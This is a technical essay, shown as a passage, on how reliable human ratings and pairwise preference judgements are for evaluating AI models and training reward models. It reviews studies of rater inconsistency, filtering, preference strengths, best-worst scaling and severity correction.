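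It isn't even clear that the ratings came from separate occasions. PRISM raters saw two answers from the same chatbot at every later turn, and two short answers could easily be identical. Several of the examples are replies in the middle of a conversation, such as thanks for some investment advice, which a person is unlikely to have typed twice word for word. If both answers were on the screen together, the rater may have moved one slider carelessly, or rated one answer lower just to pick a favourite. Neither would tell us whether opinions last. (At least one of the "Hello" ratings must come from a different turn, because a later turn has only two answers.)

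Checks of this kind also miss raters who are consistent but take a word such as "helpful" to mean different things.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests. For this analysis, they measured inconsistency in a different way. They grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of requests:

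inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same size

A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take that as a sign of weak or absent preferences, and a low ratio as a sign of valid ones.

This assumes that all the requests in a theme are about equally harmful, but PluriHarms deliberately includes mild and severe ones. Suppose five requests about child safety range from innocent to appalling. A careful rater might give them 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95, while someone who reacts only to the subject might give all five 100. The careful rater would then score as less consistent on this ratio.

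That also casts doubt on the finding that inconsistent raters are more permissive. Raters with ratios below the median gave ratings 13.2 points higher than the others, and the ratio correlated at −0.65 with a person's average rating. Someone who rates nearly everything in a serious theme between 90 and 100 has little room to vary, so the scale's upper limit could produce part of this correlation. Because 13.2 points is the difference between the two halves of the group, removing one half would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

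Ghafouri and colleagues tested how filtering raters affects verdicts by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking a majority vote, with 50 as the dividing line between harmful and harmless. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 requests (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure of 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two (28 of 150), although only the first measures the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

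Removing half the raters at random would also change some verdicts. If the share of raters who call a request harmful is spread evenly between 10% and 90%, keeping a random half would reverse the majority on about 5% of requests, or seven or eight of the 150. The filter probably changed more verdicts than that, but not many more.

### What critics might say, and the replies

One objection Ghafouri and colleagues discuss is that better statistical models of noise could account for the inconsistencies. They reply that a single model would make it harder to distinguish a response with no information about values from one that depends on the wording, and that the inconsistency is skewed towards permissiveness. The first point is sound, but the second depends on the inconsistency ratio.

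In response to a related objection, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging many ratings may not remove errors that depend on the wording. Averaging about 90 people's ratings left the 15-point difference between the reactor requests in place.

Inattention may explain the raters' inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, and that they vary with the wording and type of content. I find this only partly convincing, because someone can pass one check without reading all 150 requests carefully.

 

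Cost is another worry, since repeated ratings produce no new data. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating about 5% of items, which in their example adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. This is their most useful proposal, because exact repeats on separate days would settle most of the doubts about their figures. They leave two other objections largely unanswered: the problem may be rare in practice, and developers may come to rely less on human ratings. They also say nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

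### Scattered and polarised ratings

When many people have rated the same item, the pattern of their ratings offers another clue. Ratings spread all over the scale suggest confusion or carelessness, while two tight clusters suggest two opinions. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, studied this in three existing datasets: offensive posts and hate speech, both on three points, and toxic comments on five. They measured disagreement on each item by the variance of its ratings, and added an opposition index:

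index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of raters who chose the low, middle and high parts of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, the low part is 0 and 1, the middle is 2, and the high part is 3 and 4. The index is 1 when half the raters chose the low part and half chose the high part, and 0 when nobody chose one of those two parts. Below are the values of both measures for some invented sets of five ratings.

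| Ratings | Variance | Opposition index |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 0.64 |
| 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 3.2 | 0.40 |

The second set has the lowest variance and the highest index, because the raters form two camps that are not far apart. In the third set, a single dissenter produces the highest variance but the lowest index. We can't tell from the index whether that dissenter has an unusual opinion or clicked the wrong button. With four or five raters per item, as in two of the datasets, one careless answer can make an item look moderately polarised.

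Some of the splits reflect different ways of judging. In the dataset of offensive posts, one post criticised men who use insulting words for their girlfriends. Three people rated it 0 and two rated it 2, perhaps because some objected to the quoted words while others considered the writer's intention.

Zhang and Çöltekin trained models to predict the variance of each item's ratings from its text, and the predicted and actual variances had rank correlations of about 0.3 to 0.45. Random slips would not be predictable from the text, so at least part of the disagreement depends on the item. The correlations probably understate how much, because a variance calculated from four or five ratings is very noisy. They were highest for hate speech, where each item had about eleven ratings.

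The models were worse at finding the most divided items. When the true index was close to 1, they typically predicted about 0.4. Their F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) for detecting any disagreement about toxic comments was 0.92, but a model that always predicted disagreement would score the same, because about 85% of those comments had some disagreement.

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models predict disagreement without special training. They asked the models what share of people would give a text a certain label. On items that had divided people, models trained to reason about problems with a single right answer beat ordinary chat models in only 18% of comparisons. Step-by-step reasoning improved the ordinary models' predictions.

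### Comparing variances across scales

Variances from scales of different lengths are in different units. If half the raters choose the lowest point and half the highest, the variance is 1 on a three-point scale, 4 on a five-point scale and 2,500 on a scale from 0 to 100. Dividing every rating by k − 1, where k is the number of scale points, gives every scale a range of 1. This divides the variance by (k − 1)², which makes it 0.25 on all three scales.

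After the correction, the errors in Zhang and Çöltekin's best predictions were smaller on the five-point scale, used for toxic comments, than on the three-point scales. The uncorrected mean squared error was about 1.0 on the five-point scale and 0.2 on the three-point scales. Because these are squared errors in a variance, we divide them by (k − 1)² twice to express them relative to the range, which gives 1.0/256 = 0.004 and 0.2/16 = 0.012.

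### Groups, experts and the meaning of a score

Groups of raters may also attach different meanings to the same number. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, describe each rater by a set of response functions:

M_k(v) = P(S ≥ k | v)

This is the probability that a rater who perceives severity v gives a score S of at least k. In the cut-point model, each function jumps from 0 to 1 at a cut point, but here it can rise gradually. Groups with different functions will score the same image differently even if they perceive it the same way.

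Mishra and colleagues couldn't observe these functions directly, so they compared crowd workers' ratings of AI-generated images, from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), with the judgments of trained experts, who followed guidelines and labelled each image simply safe or unsafe. Their first measure, monotonic precision area, shows whether the share of images that the experts called unsafe rises with each higher score. The second, weighted recall area, is the probability that a worker scores a randomly chosen unsafe image above a randomly chosen safe one.

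Latinx and East Asian groups did worst on the first measure but about as well as other groups on the second. They could tell unsafe images from safe ones, but their intermediate scores predicted the experts' verdict less well. Among East Asian workers, for example, the share of unsafe images didn't rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3. Doing worse on the first measure doesn't mean that these groups were harsher or more lenient, because shifting many of the scores downwards in simulations barely changed that measure.

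The results also depend on the reference used. When Mishra and colleagues used the rest of the crowd as the reference instead of the experts, Black groups had the lowest values on both measures. The researchers suggest that the crowd's judgement may not capture harm as historically marginalised groups see it, and that the experts' guidelines may cover it better. A low value can therefore mean that a group disagrees with the reference, and the researchers warn against using it to exclude anyone.

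The experts did not always agree either, so guidelines help but don't remove the need for judgement. On average, 4.09 of the five experts gave the same verdict on an image, which means that two chosen at random agreed on between 64% and 73% of images. Coin flips would produce an average majority of 3.44 and 50% agreement.

Most of the crowd's disagreement was within demographic groups. When Mishra and colleagues divided workers by gender and ethnicity, chance-corrected agreement was 0.21 to 0.29 within groups and 0.23 to 0.26 between each group and the others. East Asian men agreed slightly more with workers in other groups than with one another. This fits the PluriHarms finding that raters' traits explain little of the variation. Choosing raters from one background would therefore not make their ratings much more consistent.

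### Five points used as two

Raters can also use little of a scale besides its two ends. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) first rated questions about scientific papers from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding in the paper. After a quarter of the work, over 85% of the ratings were either 1 or 5, so they switched to a yes-or-no scale. The raters were the researchers themselves, so a lack of training or unfamiliarity with the task doesn't explain the pattern.

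When raters mostly choose the two ends of a five-point scale, the scale effectively has fewer points, so raters agree more often by chance. If 85% of ratings are split evenly between the ends and the rest are spread evenly over the middle three points, chance agreement is 37%, compared with 20% if raters used all five points equally.

The switch to two points may have lost little information if most questions really were either good or bad. But the ratings would have the same distribution if raters saw intermediate cases and rounded them to the nearest end. To find out, people could compare pairs of questions that had both received a 5. If they consistently preferred the same ones, the five-point ratings missed real differences.

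## Comparisons that ask how much better one answer is

Asking people to compare two answers can reveal differences that single ratings miss, such as which of two answers rated 5 is better. It also partly solves the problem of severity, because someone who rates everything two points low still knows which answer they prefer. For these reasons, much of the data for training reward models consists of comparisons. For many datasets, raters also say how much better the preferred answer is, because a choice alone doesn't distinguish a clear win from a near tie.

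*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset, collected for the chipmaker NVIDIA, in which more than 6,400 people compared about 40,000 pairs of chatbot answers. They could rate the first answer much better (−3), better (−2) or slightly better (−1), or the second slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). The scale has no zero, so raters had to pick a side unless they chose a separate option, "neither response is valid". Some raters were experts, since those who judged code needed work experience as software engineers. Other datasets use five labels, with a middle one for answers that are about equally good.

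Each of these numbers combines a judgement of which answer is better (the direction) with a judgement of how much better it is (the strength). Two raters who answer 1 and 3 agree on direction but not strength. Two raters who answer −1 and 1 are also two points apart, but they prefer different answers. Quadratically weighted kappa penalises both disagreements equally.

Comparing two answers removes the effect of a rater's severity on which answer they prefer, but not on how much better they say it is. Workers from one labelling company, Scale AI, mostly gave strengths around 2 in either direction, while those from another, Translated, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies trained their workers differently or that Translated's workers had easier prompts. Because the two groups judged different prompts, we can't tell from the data which explanation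 is right.

### What filtering does to agreement

Wang and colleagues report a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.89, partly because they filtered the ratings. Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped the pair if even those spanned more than two points. They also dropped a pair if anyone had marked it as having no valid answer.

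The scale has no zero, so votes for opposite sides are at least two points apart, as −1 and 1 are. Such votes can pass the filter only if all of them say "slightly better", because −1 and 2 are already three points apart. Even these comparisons drop out before training. The final label is the average of the three votes, rounded to a whole number, so votes of 1, 1 and −1 give a label of 0, which Wang and colleagues exclude as a tie. The reward model is therefore trained only on pairs for which all three remaining raters chose the same side.

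Agreement can be much lower when researchers keep every vote. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts chose the same side 71.4% of the time, and all three did so on 57.8% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.43 overall, ranging from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law. The task was different, so filtering may not explain the whole gap. But a kappa calculated after removing the worst disagreements is a poor measure of how well people agreed before the filtering.

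### Hiding one rater's vote

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether the preference strengths in HelpSteer3 predict agreement on which answer is better. They hid one rater's vote, checked that the others had all preferred the same answer, and averaged the others' strengths. They then checked whether the hidden vote was for that answer, and repeated this for every rater.

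| Average strength given by the others | Hidden votes | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher in the top group than in the bottom one (95% confidence interval: 3.0 to 4.3). Khorasani and colleagues caution that the 100% rates apply only where the remaining raters agree.

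The filter alone would produce both 100% figures. If two raters' strengths average more than 1.5, at least one of them gave a 2 or a 3. A vote for the other answer would be at least three points away from that rating, and Wang and colleagues had already removed such cases. Even in the bottom group, the hidden vote can differ in direction only if both other raters said "slightly better". That group's average strength of 1.229 implies that this was true of about 54% of the votes. All 118 disagreements must be among those votes, so their disagreement rate is about 6.7%. The rate would probably be higher without the filter, because some people would have strongly preferred the other answer.

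The audit also can't show that the strengths are evenly spaced, as Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge. Agreement on direction could rise with strength whether "slightly better", "better" and "much better" stand for differences in quality of 1, 2 and 3 units or of 1, 5 and 50. Once agreement reaches 100% for two strengths, it can't show how far apart they are. Raters might also vote more strongly because the question was clearer, rather than because the answers were further apart in quality.

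### Training on the strengths

Khorasani and colleagues also tested whether strengths improve training. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats the model's own probabilities as implying a score for each answer, and widens the gap Δ between the preferred answer's score and the other's. A version with margins demands a wider gap for stronger preferences:

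loss = −log σ(Δ − τk)

Here σ is the logistic function, k is the strength from 1 to 3, and τ sets the size of the margin. With τ = 0, this is ordinary DPO, which ignores strength. Using k directly assumes that the strengths are evenly spaced.

An existing reward model compared the results with those of ordinary DPO on 800 prompts, for language models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of wins, counting each tie as half a win.

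| Method | Uses strength | 1 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins only | Yes | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| SimPO (corrects for answer length) | No | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| Margins and length correction | Yes | – | 56.6% |
| Margins, length correction and a learned scale for each prompt | Yes | 61.5% | 65.3% |

Adding margins alone made no detectable difference to the smaller model. The larger model improved slightly, with a confidence interval of 51.4% to 58.2%, but its average reward was not clearly higher. The full method did much better, but it also corrects for length and learns how sharply to penalise errors on each prompt. Without the learned scale, it did no better on the larger model than SimPO, which does not use preference strength. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the other changes. Even the small gain is uncertain, because Khorasani and colleagues trained with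 a single random seed and used a model as the judge in this test.

Wang and colleagues instead give stronger preferences more weight when they train the reward model. They chose this method because work on a previous version of the dataset had found that it worked better than ignoring strength or adding margins.

### The same people three days later

HelpSteer3 doesn't show whether someone who calls an answer slightly better would say so again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with people comparing answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices.

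| First judgement | Same side after three days | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These people were the best possible judges of which answer they wanted, yet about a third of their choices changed the second time. Some of these changes were moves to "about the same" rather than reversals. In the main data, 18% of judgements were ties. If people had chosen at random the second time, with the same share of ties, they would have picked the same side 41% of the time.

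The sample is too small to show that strong preferences last longer. Treating the 75 judgements as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 74% for "slightly better" and 60% to 84% for "much better". The true intervals are probably wider, since only ten people made all the judgements. The difference is still in the expected direction, because a small change of mind is enough to reverse a slight preference.

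The researchers responded by modelling only the clear preferences, which made up 291 of the 673 judgements that favoured one side. That probably removes some noise but also the closest cases, so a model that does well on the remaining pairs may still be poor at choosing between two good answers.

Comparisons can be more repeatable over a shorter period. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed each expert 30 pairs of paintings a second time, and the experts gave the same answer between 78% and 93% of the time. As few as ten other pairs could come between the two showings, so some experts may have remembered their first answer.

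### Merging five labels into three

Merging the labels on each side of a scale can separate disagreement about strength from disagreement about direction. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of chatbot answers on a five-label scale. They measured disagreement by Shannon entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same label and rises as the votes spread out. In one analysis, they also merged the two labels on each side, leaving "prefer 1", "similar" and "prefer 2".

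Some invented votes show what merging does. Each row lists how many of 25 people said that A was much better, A was slightly better, the two were similar, B was slightly better, or B was much better.

| Votes | Entropy with five labels | Entropy with three labels |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 13, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0, 12, 0, 13, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2.32 | 1.52 |

In the first row, everyone prefers A and disagrees only about how much, so merging removes all the disagreement. In the second, people disagree about which answer is better, and merging doesn't reduce the disagreement. Merging can never increase the entropy, so lower entropy on three labels doesn't mean people agreed more.

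Merging also changes which items count as the most disputed. Jiang and colleagues tested how well reward models' scores matched people's average ratings on such items. The correlation was 0.33 on the full set. On the 30 most disputed items, it was −0.07 when they used five labels to select them and 0.15 when they used three. On the 60 most disputed items, the order was reversed, at 0.18 and 0.08. Correlations based on so few items are imprecise, so these results don't favour either version. (The full-set figure is the one for single ratings from 1 to 5, so this test may have merged those ratings and not the comparison labels.)

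Chance-corrected agreement can rise when researchers merge labels that people confuse. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), people looked for arguments with an unstated premise or an unstated conclusion. Merging these two categories raised Krippendorff's alpha in every batch. The gains ranged from 0.006 to 0.108 and were larger where agreement had been lower.

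The treatment of ties matters at least as much. *ReFigBench* (2026) compared how an automated judge and people chose between reconstructed scientific figures. When the person had a preference, the judge picked the same side 72.4% of the time. When ties counted as a third answer, agreement fell to about 51%. People had called 30% of the pairs ties, while the judge rarely gave equal scores, so it disagreed with people on almost all of those pairs. An agreement rate that excludes ties is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many ties the researchers left out.

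### Picking the best and the worst

Comparing every pair takes a lot of work, since 100 items form 4,950 pairs. Best-worst scaling reduces the work by showing a rater a small set, usually of four items, and asking for the best and the worst. If the rater picks A as best and D as worst, then A beats the other three, and B and C both beat D. These two choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. An item's score is the percentage of times raters chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst.

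*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale. Crowd workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were. The researchers collected the same number of judgements with each method, split each set randomly into halves, and correlated the rankings from the two halves.

| Measure | Nine-point ratings | Best-worst scaling |
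|---|---|---|
| Reliability with 10 judgements per term | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Judgements per term needed for 0.95 | 10 | 3 |
| Times workers read each term to reach 0.95 | 10 | 12 |

The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.66 for a single rating per term and at least 0.83 for a single best-worst judgement per term. But each best-worst judgement requires reading four terms, which the last row accounts for. Per term read, the ratings were at least as reliable. Kiritchenko and Mohammad didn't compare the mental effort of the two tasks, so reliability per minute is unknown. Best-worst scaling would reach a reliability of 0.95 in less time than ratings only if each question took less than about 3.3 times as long as a rating.

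Best-worst scaling had the largest advantage over ratings on difficult phrases. For positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", reliability was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. All 83 phrases were on the positive side of the scale, which makes them harder to rank by either method, but reliability fell far more with ratings.

Workers also rated 180 terms twice, from a few minutes to a few days apart, and changed 37% of their ratings. The workers who rated robot movements from 0 to 10 were much less consistent, changing about 75%. It may be easier to decide how positive a familiar word is than to rate a robot's movement.

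### Ratings and comparisons by the same experts

Zhao and colleagues had the same people both rate and compare the same items. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, in three groups of five, first rated 50 paintings each from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition. After two days' rest, each specialist compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities, choosing one painting or a tie.

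| Measure | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between two experts' rankings | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Fleiss' kappa on the same pairs | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 28.7% | 42.4% |
| Average time per painting or pair | 34 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Average total time per expert | 28 minutes | 7.2 hours |

Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into choices to calculate kappa, so a 4 against a 3 counted as a preference and two 4s counted as a tie. This is much fairer than using the raw scores, on which all five experts agreed for only 5.7% of paintings.

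Each comparison was therefore more reliable than a rating and took only slightly longer. But ranking 50 paintings took far more comparisons than ratings, so ratings gave much more reliability per minute in this experiment. If we treat the correlations in the first row as the reliability of one expert, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.77 for the average of two experts' ratings. Those two experts would need about an hour in total, and their combined ranking would be slightly more reliable than one expert's ranking after seven hours of comparisons.

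The difference in effort could be smaller in practice, because 612 pairs were probably more than necessary. When Zhao and colleagues used a language model's comparisons as a stand-in, the ranking settled well before that many. Some of the ratings' lower agreement comes from the coarse scale. Many paintings received equal scores, and one expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 81% of ratings. A longer scale might have helped the other experts, though perhaps not that one. The fixed order may also have favoured comparisons, because the experts already knew the paintings when they compared them. Non-experts might gain more from comparing, because they lack a trained sense of what a 4 looks like.

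### Answers that are both bad

Comparisons don't record how good the answers are overall. Two answers that deserve 2 and 3 out of 10 can get the same "slightly better" rating as two that deserve 8 and 9. In the usual model of comparisons, only the difference between the two scores matters. A reward model trained this way can learn to score the less harmful of two harmful answers higher without learning that both are unacceptable. HelpSteer3's raters could say that neither answer was valid, but Wang and colleagues removed those cases, so the reward model isn't trained on them.

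The same problem affects comparisons between groups of items. Zhao and colleagues' experts compared landscapes only with landscapes, so their choices can't show whether the best landscape is better than the best flower painting.

Zhao and colleagues solved this by combining ratings with comparisons. For each type of painting and each quality, they picked three to six paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, and used them as fixed points on the 1–5 scale. They then used the comparisons to place the other paintings between these anchors. With the anchors, two ways of turning comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.16 points. Without them, the average difference was 0.28 points, though both ways still put the paintings in almost the same order. The ratings that supplied the anchors took about 7 of the project's 115 hours.

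## Combining several raters

To get more precise ratings, a project can use a finer scale or ask more people to rate each item. The cut-point model quantifies the effect of both options. In the earlier example, raters' impressions of a clip differ by 0.15 of the range on average, so each rater has a noise variance of about 0.0177.

### A finer scale or another rater

A seven-point scale adds a rounding variance of 0.0017, so a single rating has an error variance of about 0.0194. A 101-point scale removes almost all the rounding error, which lowers the error variance to 0.0177, a 9% reduction. Averaging three people's seven-point ratings lowers it from 0.0194 to 0.0065, a reduction of two thirds.

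| Scale points | One rater | Three raters | Ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0210 | 0.0070 | 0.0021 |
| 7 | 0.0194 | 0.0065 | 0.0019 |
| 11 | 0.0184 | 0.0061 | 0.0018 |
| 101 | 0.0177 | 0.0059 | 0.0018 |

Extra raters cost money, though, whereas the workers who rated the robot took no longer with eleven points than with two. Suppose a budget covers 300 ratings, three for each of 100 clips. Switching from seven points to 101 would help about as much as 29 additional ratings if people's noise stayed the same, but the gain disappears if the longer scale raises the standard deviation of that noise by about 5%. Preston and Colman's results, taken at face value, imply a rise of about a third between nine points and 101.

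Averaging across raters removes rounding error only if there is enough noise to spread their ratings over neighbouring points. Here the noise has a standard deviation of 0.133 and a category on the seven-point scale is 0.143 wide, so averaging removes nearly all of the rounding error. If the standard deviation were only a tenth of a category's width, most raters would choose the same point, and over 40% of the rounding variance would remain however many people rated the clip. On a good-or-bad scale, even a large panel would also struggle to tell which of two clips near the same end is better. In the model, 98.8% of raters call a clip at 0.8 good and 99.9% call a clip at 0.9 good.

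The table also assumes that raters make independent errors. If their errors correlate at 0.2, three seven-point ratings give 0.0090 instead of 0.0065, and adding more raters cannot bring the figure below 0.0039, the value for five independent raters.

### More raters or more items

With a fixed number of ratings, each extra rater on one item leaves another item unrated. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the ratings are for. Suppose someone wants to know how good a robot is on average, and spends B ratings on clips of it, with m ratings per clip. The error variance of the average is

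(m × σ²ᵢ + σ²ₙ) / B

where σ²ᵢ is the variance between clips and σ²ₙ the error variance of one rating. For evenly spread clips on seven points this is 0.103/B with one rating per clip and 0.269/B with three. One rating per clip is always best for this purpose, because a new clip averages out the differences between clips as well as the noise.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) simulated evaluations from expert ratings and found that rankings of machine translation systems were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings each on half as many documents. It also cites 2015 work in which scoring an individual translation well took at least 15 crowd ratings. In three collections of emotion labels studied in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), a second additional label on an item improved predictions only about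 a third as much as the first. Spreading the labels over more items worked better at all 15 budgets tested, significantly so at 14.

By contrast, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that comparisons between two AI models could be more reproducible with as many as 100 responses per item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings to see how many it takes to detect that a simulated model is worse than another. For the safety of chatbot conversations, 1,000 ratings were enough when the test compared how people's answers were distributed, and they worked best as 100 raters on each of ten conversations. For toxic comments, one rater per comment was best when the test only checked each comment's most common label. A project therefore needs many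 raters per item to measure how opinion divides, but few to estimate only an average over items.

Pandita and colleagues also found that ignoring who gave which rating makes results look too certain. In the toxicity data, the same people rated batches of 20 comments. When the simulation kept each batch and its raters together, the number of ratings needed for that most-common-label test rose from 500 to 2,500. One harsh rater affects a whole batch, so 20 ratings from one person provide less information than 20 ratings from different people.

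### Panels that agree with themselves

In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (2020), Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues tested how many non-experts it takes to match an expert. They asked 49 journalism students and 26 Upwork freelancers to rate the credibility of 50 climate and environment articles on a scale of 1 to 5. Three climate scientists and three journalists rated the same articles. Bhuiyan and colleagues then drew random panels of 1 to 25 students or freelancers and correlated each panel's average with the experts' average.

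| Panels of 15 compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| A panel of 15 from the other crowd group | 0.9 |
| Three journalists | 0.87 |
| Three scientists | 0.72 |

Going from 15 raters to 25 brought the panels no closer to the scientists. That plateau isn't surprising in itself, since by the Spearman-Brown formula the ten extra raters should add only about 0.01. The level is more revealing. If the crowd and the scientists had been judging the same thing, the noise in both averages would still have allowed a correlation of about 0.91. (In fairness to the crowd, each scientist's ratings correlated at only 0.62 to 0.72 with those of the other two.)

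The experts' written reasons suggest what the crowd was missing. Scientists mostly cited evidence, accuracy and impartiality, while journalists relied heavily on the publication's reputation. All three journalists gave one BBC article a 5 and all three scientists gave it a 3. One scientist objected that the word "hothouse" in the headline suggested runaway warming, which can't happen on Earth. Most people recognise the BBC, but few could spot that problem, and asking 25 people instead of 15 doesn't help. Bhuiyan and colleagues suggest asking crowds narrower questions that match the criteria of a particular kind of expert.

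A much larger study of photographs found the same pattern. In *KonIQ-10k* (Hosu, Lin and colleagues, 2019), 1,459 crowd workers rated the technical quality of 10,073 images on a five-point scale, with at least 120 ratings per image. A single rating had an ICC of only 0.46. But when Hosu and colleagues split the workers into random halves, with about 58 ratings per image in each, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.973. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.98, so the workers' errors behaved much as the formula assumes.

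The crowd workers' averages still differed from those of 11 professional photographers. On 187 images that both groups had rated, the typical error (the root mean square) levelled off at 11.35 points out of 100 as the number of workers grew. Subtracting the noise in the photographers' own average, which had a standard error of 6.63 points, leaves a difference of about 9 points that more workers could not remove. Part of this difference comes from how the two groups judged blur. Workers scored 27 of the 187 images clearly lower than the photographers did, and 11 of those had a shallow depth of field, which photographers treat as an artistic effect.

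The workers' close agreement is also partly due to filtering. Hosu and colleagues let workers continue only if they matched the photographers on at least 70% of test questions, and later removed 68 workers whose ratings correlated too weakly with the crowd's average. As with HelpSteer3, this filtering raises agreement but is not evidence that the average is right.

### Standardising each rater's scores

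The simplest correction for differences in severity converts each person's ratings into z-scores before averaging them, as *MCIQA-2K* (2026) does for the quality of colourised images:

z = (rating − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

With z-scores, someone who rates three clips 6, 7 and 8 and someone who rates them 2, 4 and 6 both end up with −1, 0 and 1. Hosu and colleagues instead stretched each worker's ratings so that the lowest became 1 and the highest 100, but with this method one careless extreme rating can shift all the worker's other ratings. *ReasonEdit* (2026) argues that z-scores are poorly suited to ratings from 1 to 5, which are discrete and often lopsided. It replaces each rating with its percentile among the same person's ratings. If 30% of someone's ratings are below 4 and 60% are 4s, a 4 becomes the 60th percentile, which is the 30% below it plus half of the 4s.

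In the translation study, z-scores gave more stable rankings than the other methods tested. The benefit was modest when one rater scored every system's translation of a document, and larger when the work was unevenly divided or different raters scored different systems. Having one person rate all versions of an item provides much of the same benefit without any correction. This roughly doubled the stability of the rankings in the English–German data.

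Standardising does harm when a rater's average depends more on the items than on the rater's severity. The survey *Trust your neighbors* (2021) describes a shopper who gives everything top marks. Standardising treats this shopper as easy to please, but they may be hard to please and buy only what they are sure to like. Even when clips are assigned at random, a rater who sees only five may get an unusually good set. If clip quality is evenly spread, the average quality of five clips has a variance of 0.0167, almost as much as the error in a single rating. Subtracting the rater's mean therefore helps only if raters' severity varies by more than about 1.3 points on a 0–10 scale. With 50 clips per rater, this threshold falls to about 0.4 points.

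This is probably one reason John Langford, programme chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, found reviewer normalisation "significantly harmful". *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes him and adds another reason, which is that people's scales may differ by more than a shift and a stretch. For example, scores of 0.2 and 0.3 from a moderate reviewer might mean the same as 0.1 and 0.9 from an extreme one.

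Wang and Shah prove that ratings can contain useful information beyond the order in which each person ranks items, although some researchers conclude that only the order can be trusted. Suppose two reviewers with unknown scales each score one of two papers, assigned at random. A harsh reviewer may make the better paper look worse, but if the papers had been swapped, the better one would have led by a larger margin. A rule that picks the higher-scoring paper with a probability that grows with the gap is therefore right more often than a coin toss, whatever the two scales are. The advantage may be tiny, and the main proof assumes that reviewers make no random errors.

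### Estimating severity and quality together

If raters overlap on some items, we can tell a harsh rater from one who saw bad clips. Suppose Ana gives clip 1 an 8 and clip 2 a 6, while Ben gives clip 2 a 4 and clip 3 a 5. Clips 2 and 3 both average 5. But Ben scored clip 2 two points lower than Ana did, so his 5 for clip 3 would be a 7 from her. On Ana's scale, clip 3 is therefore better than clip 2, which she gave a 6.

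One shared clip isn't enough to estimate raters' severity when ratings are noisy, so the usual method estimates every clip's quality and every rater's severity together. A penalty on large severities keeps the severity estimates near zero for people who have rated few clips. According to *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014), John Platt built a model of this type for a machine-learning conference in 2002. The people deciding on papers see the corrected scores next to the originals.

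A more elaborate version, the many-facet Rasch model, also estimates where the scale points lie. As Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it, for item n, question i, rater j and scale point k:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

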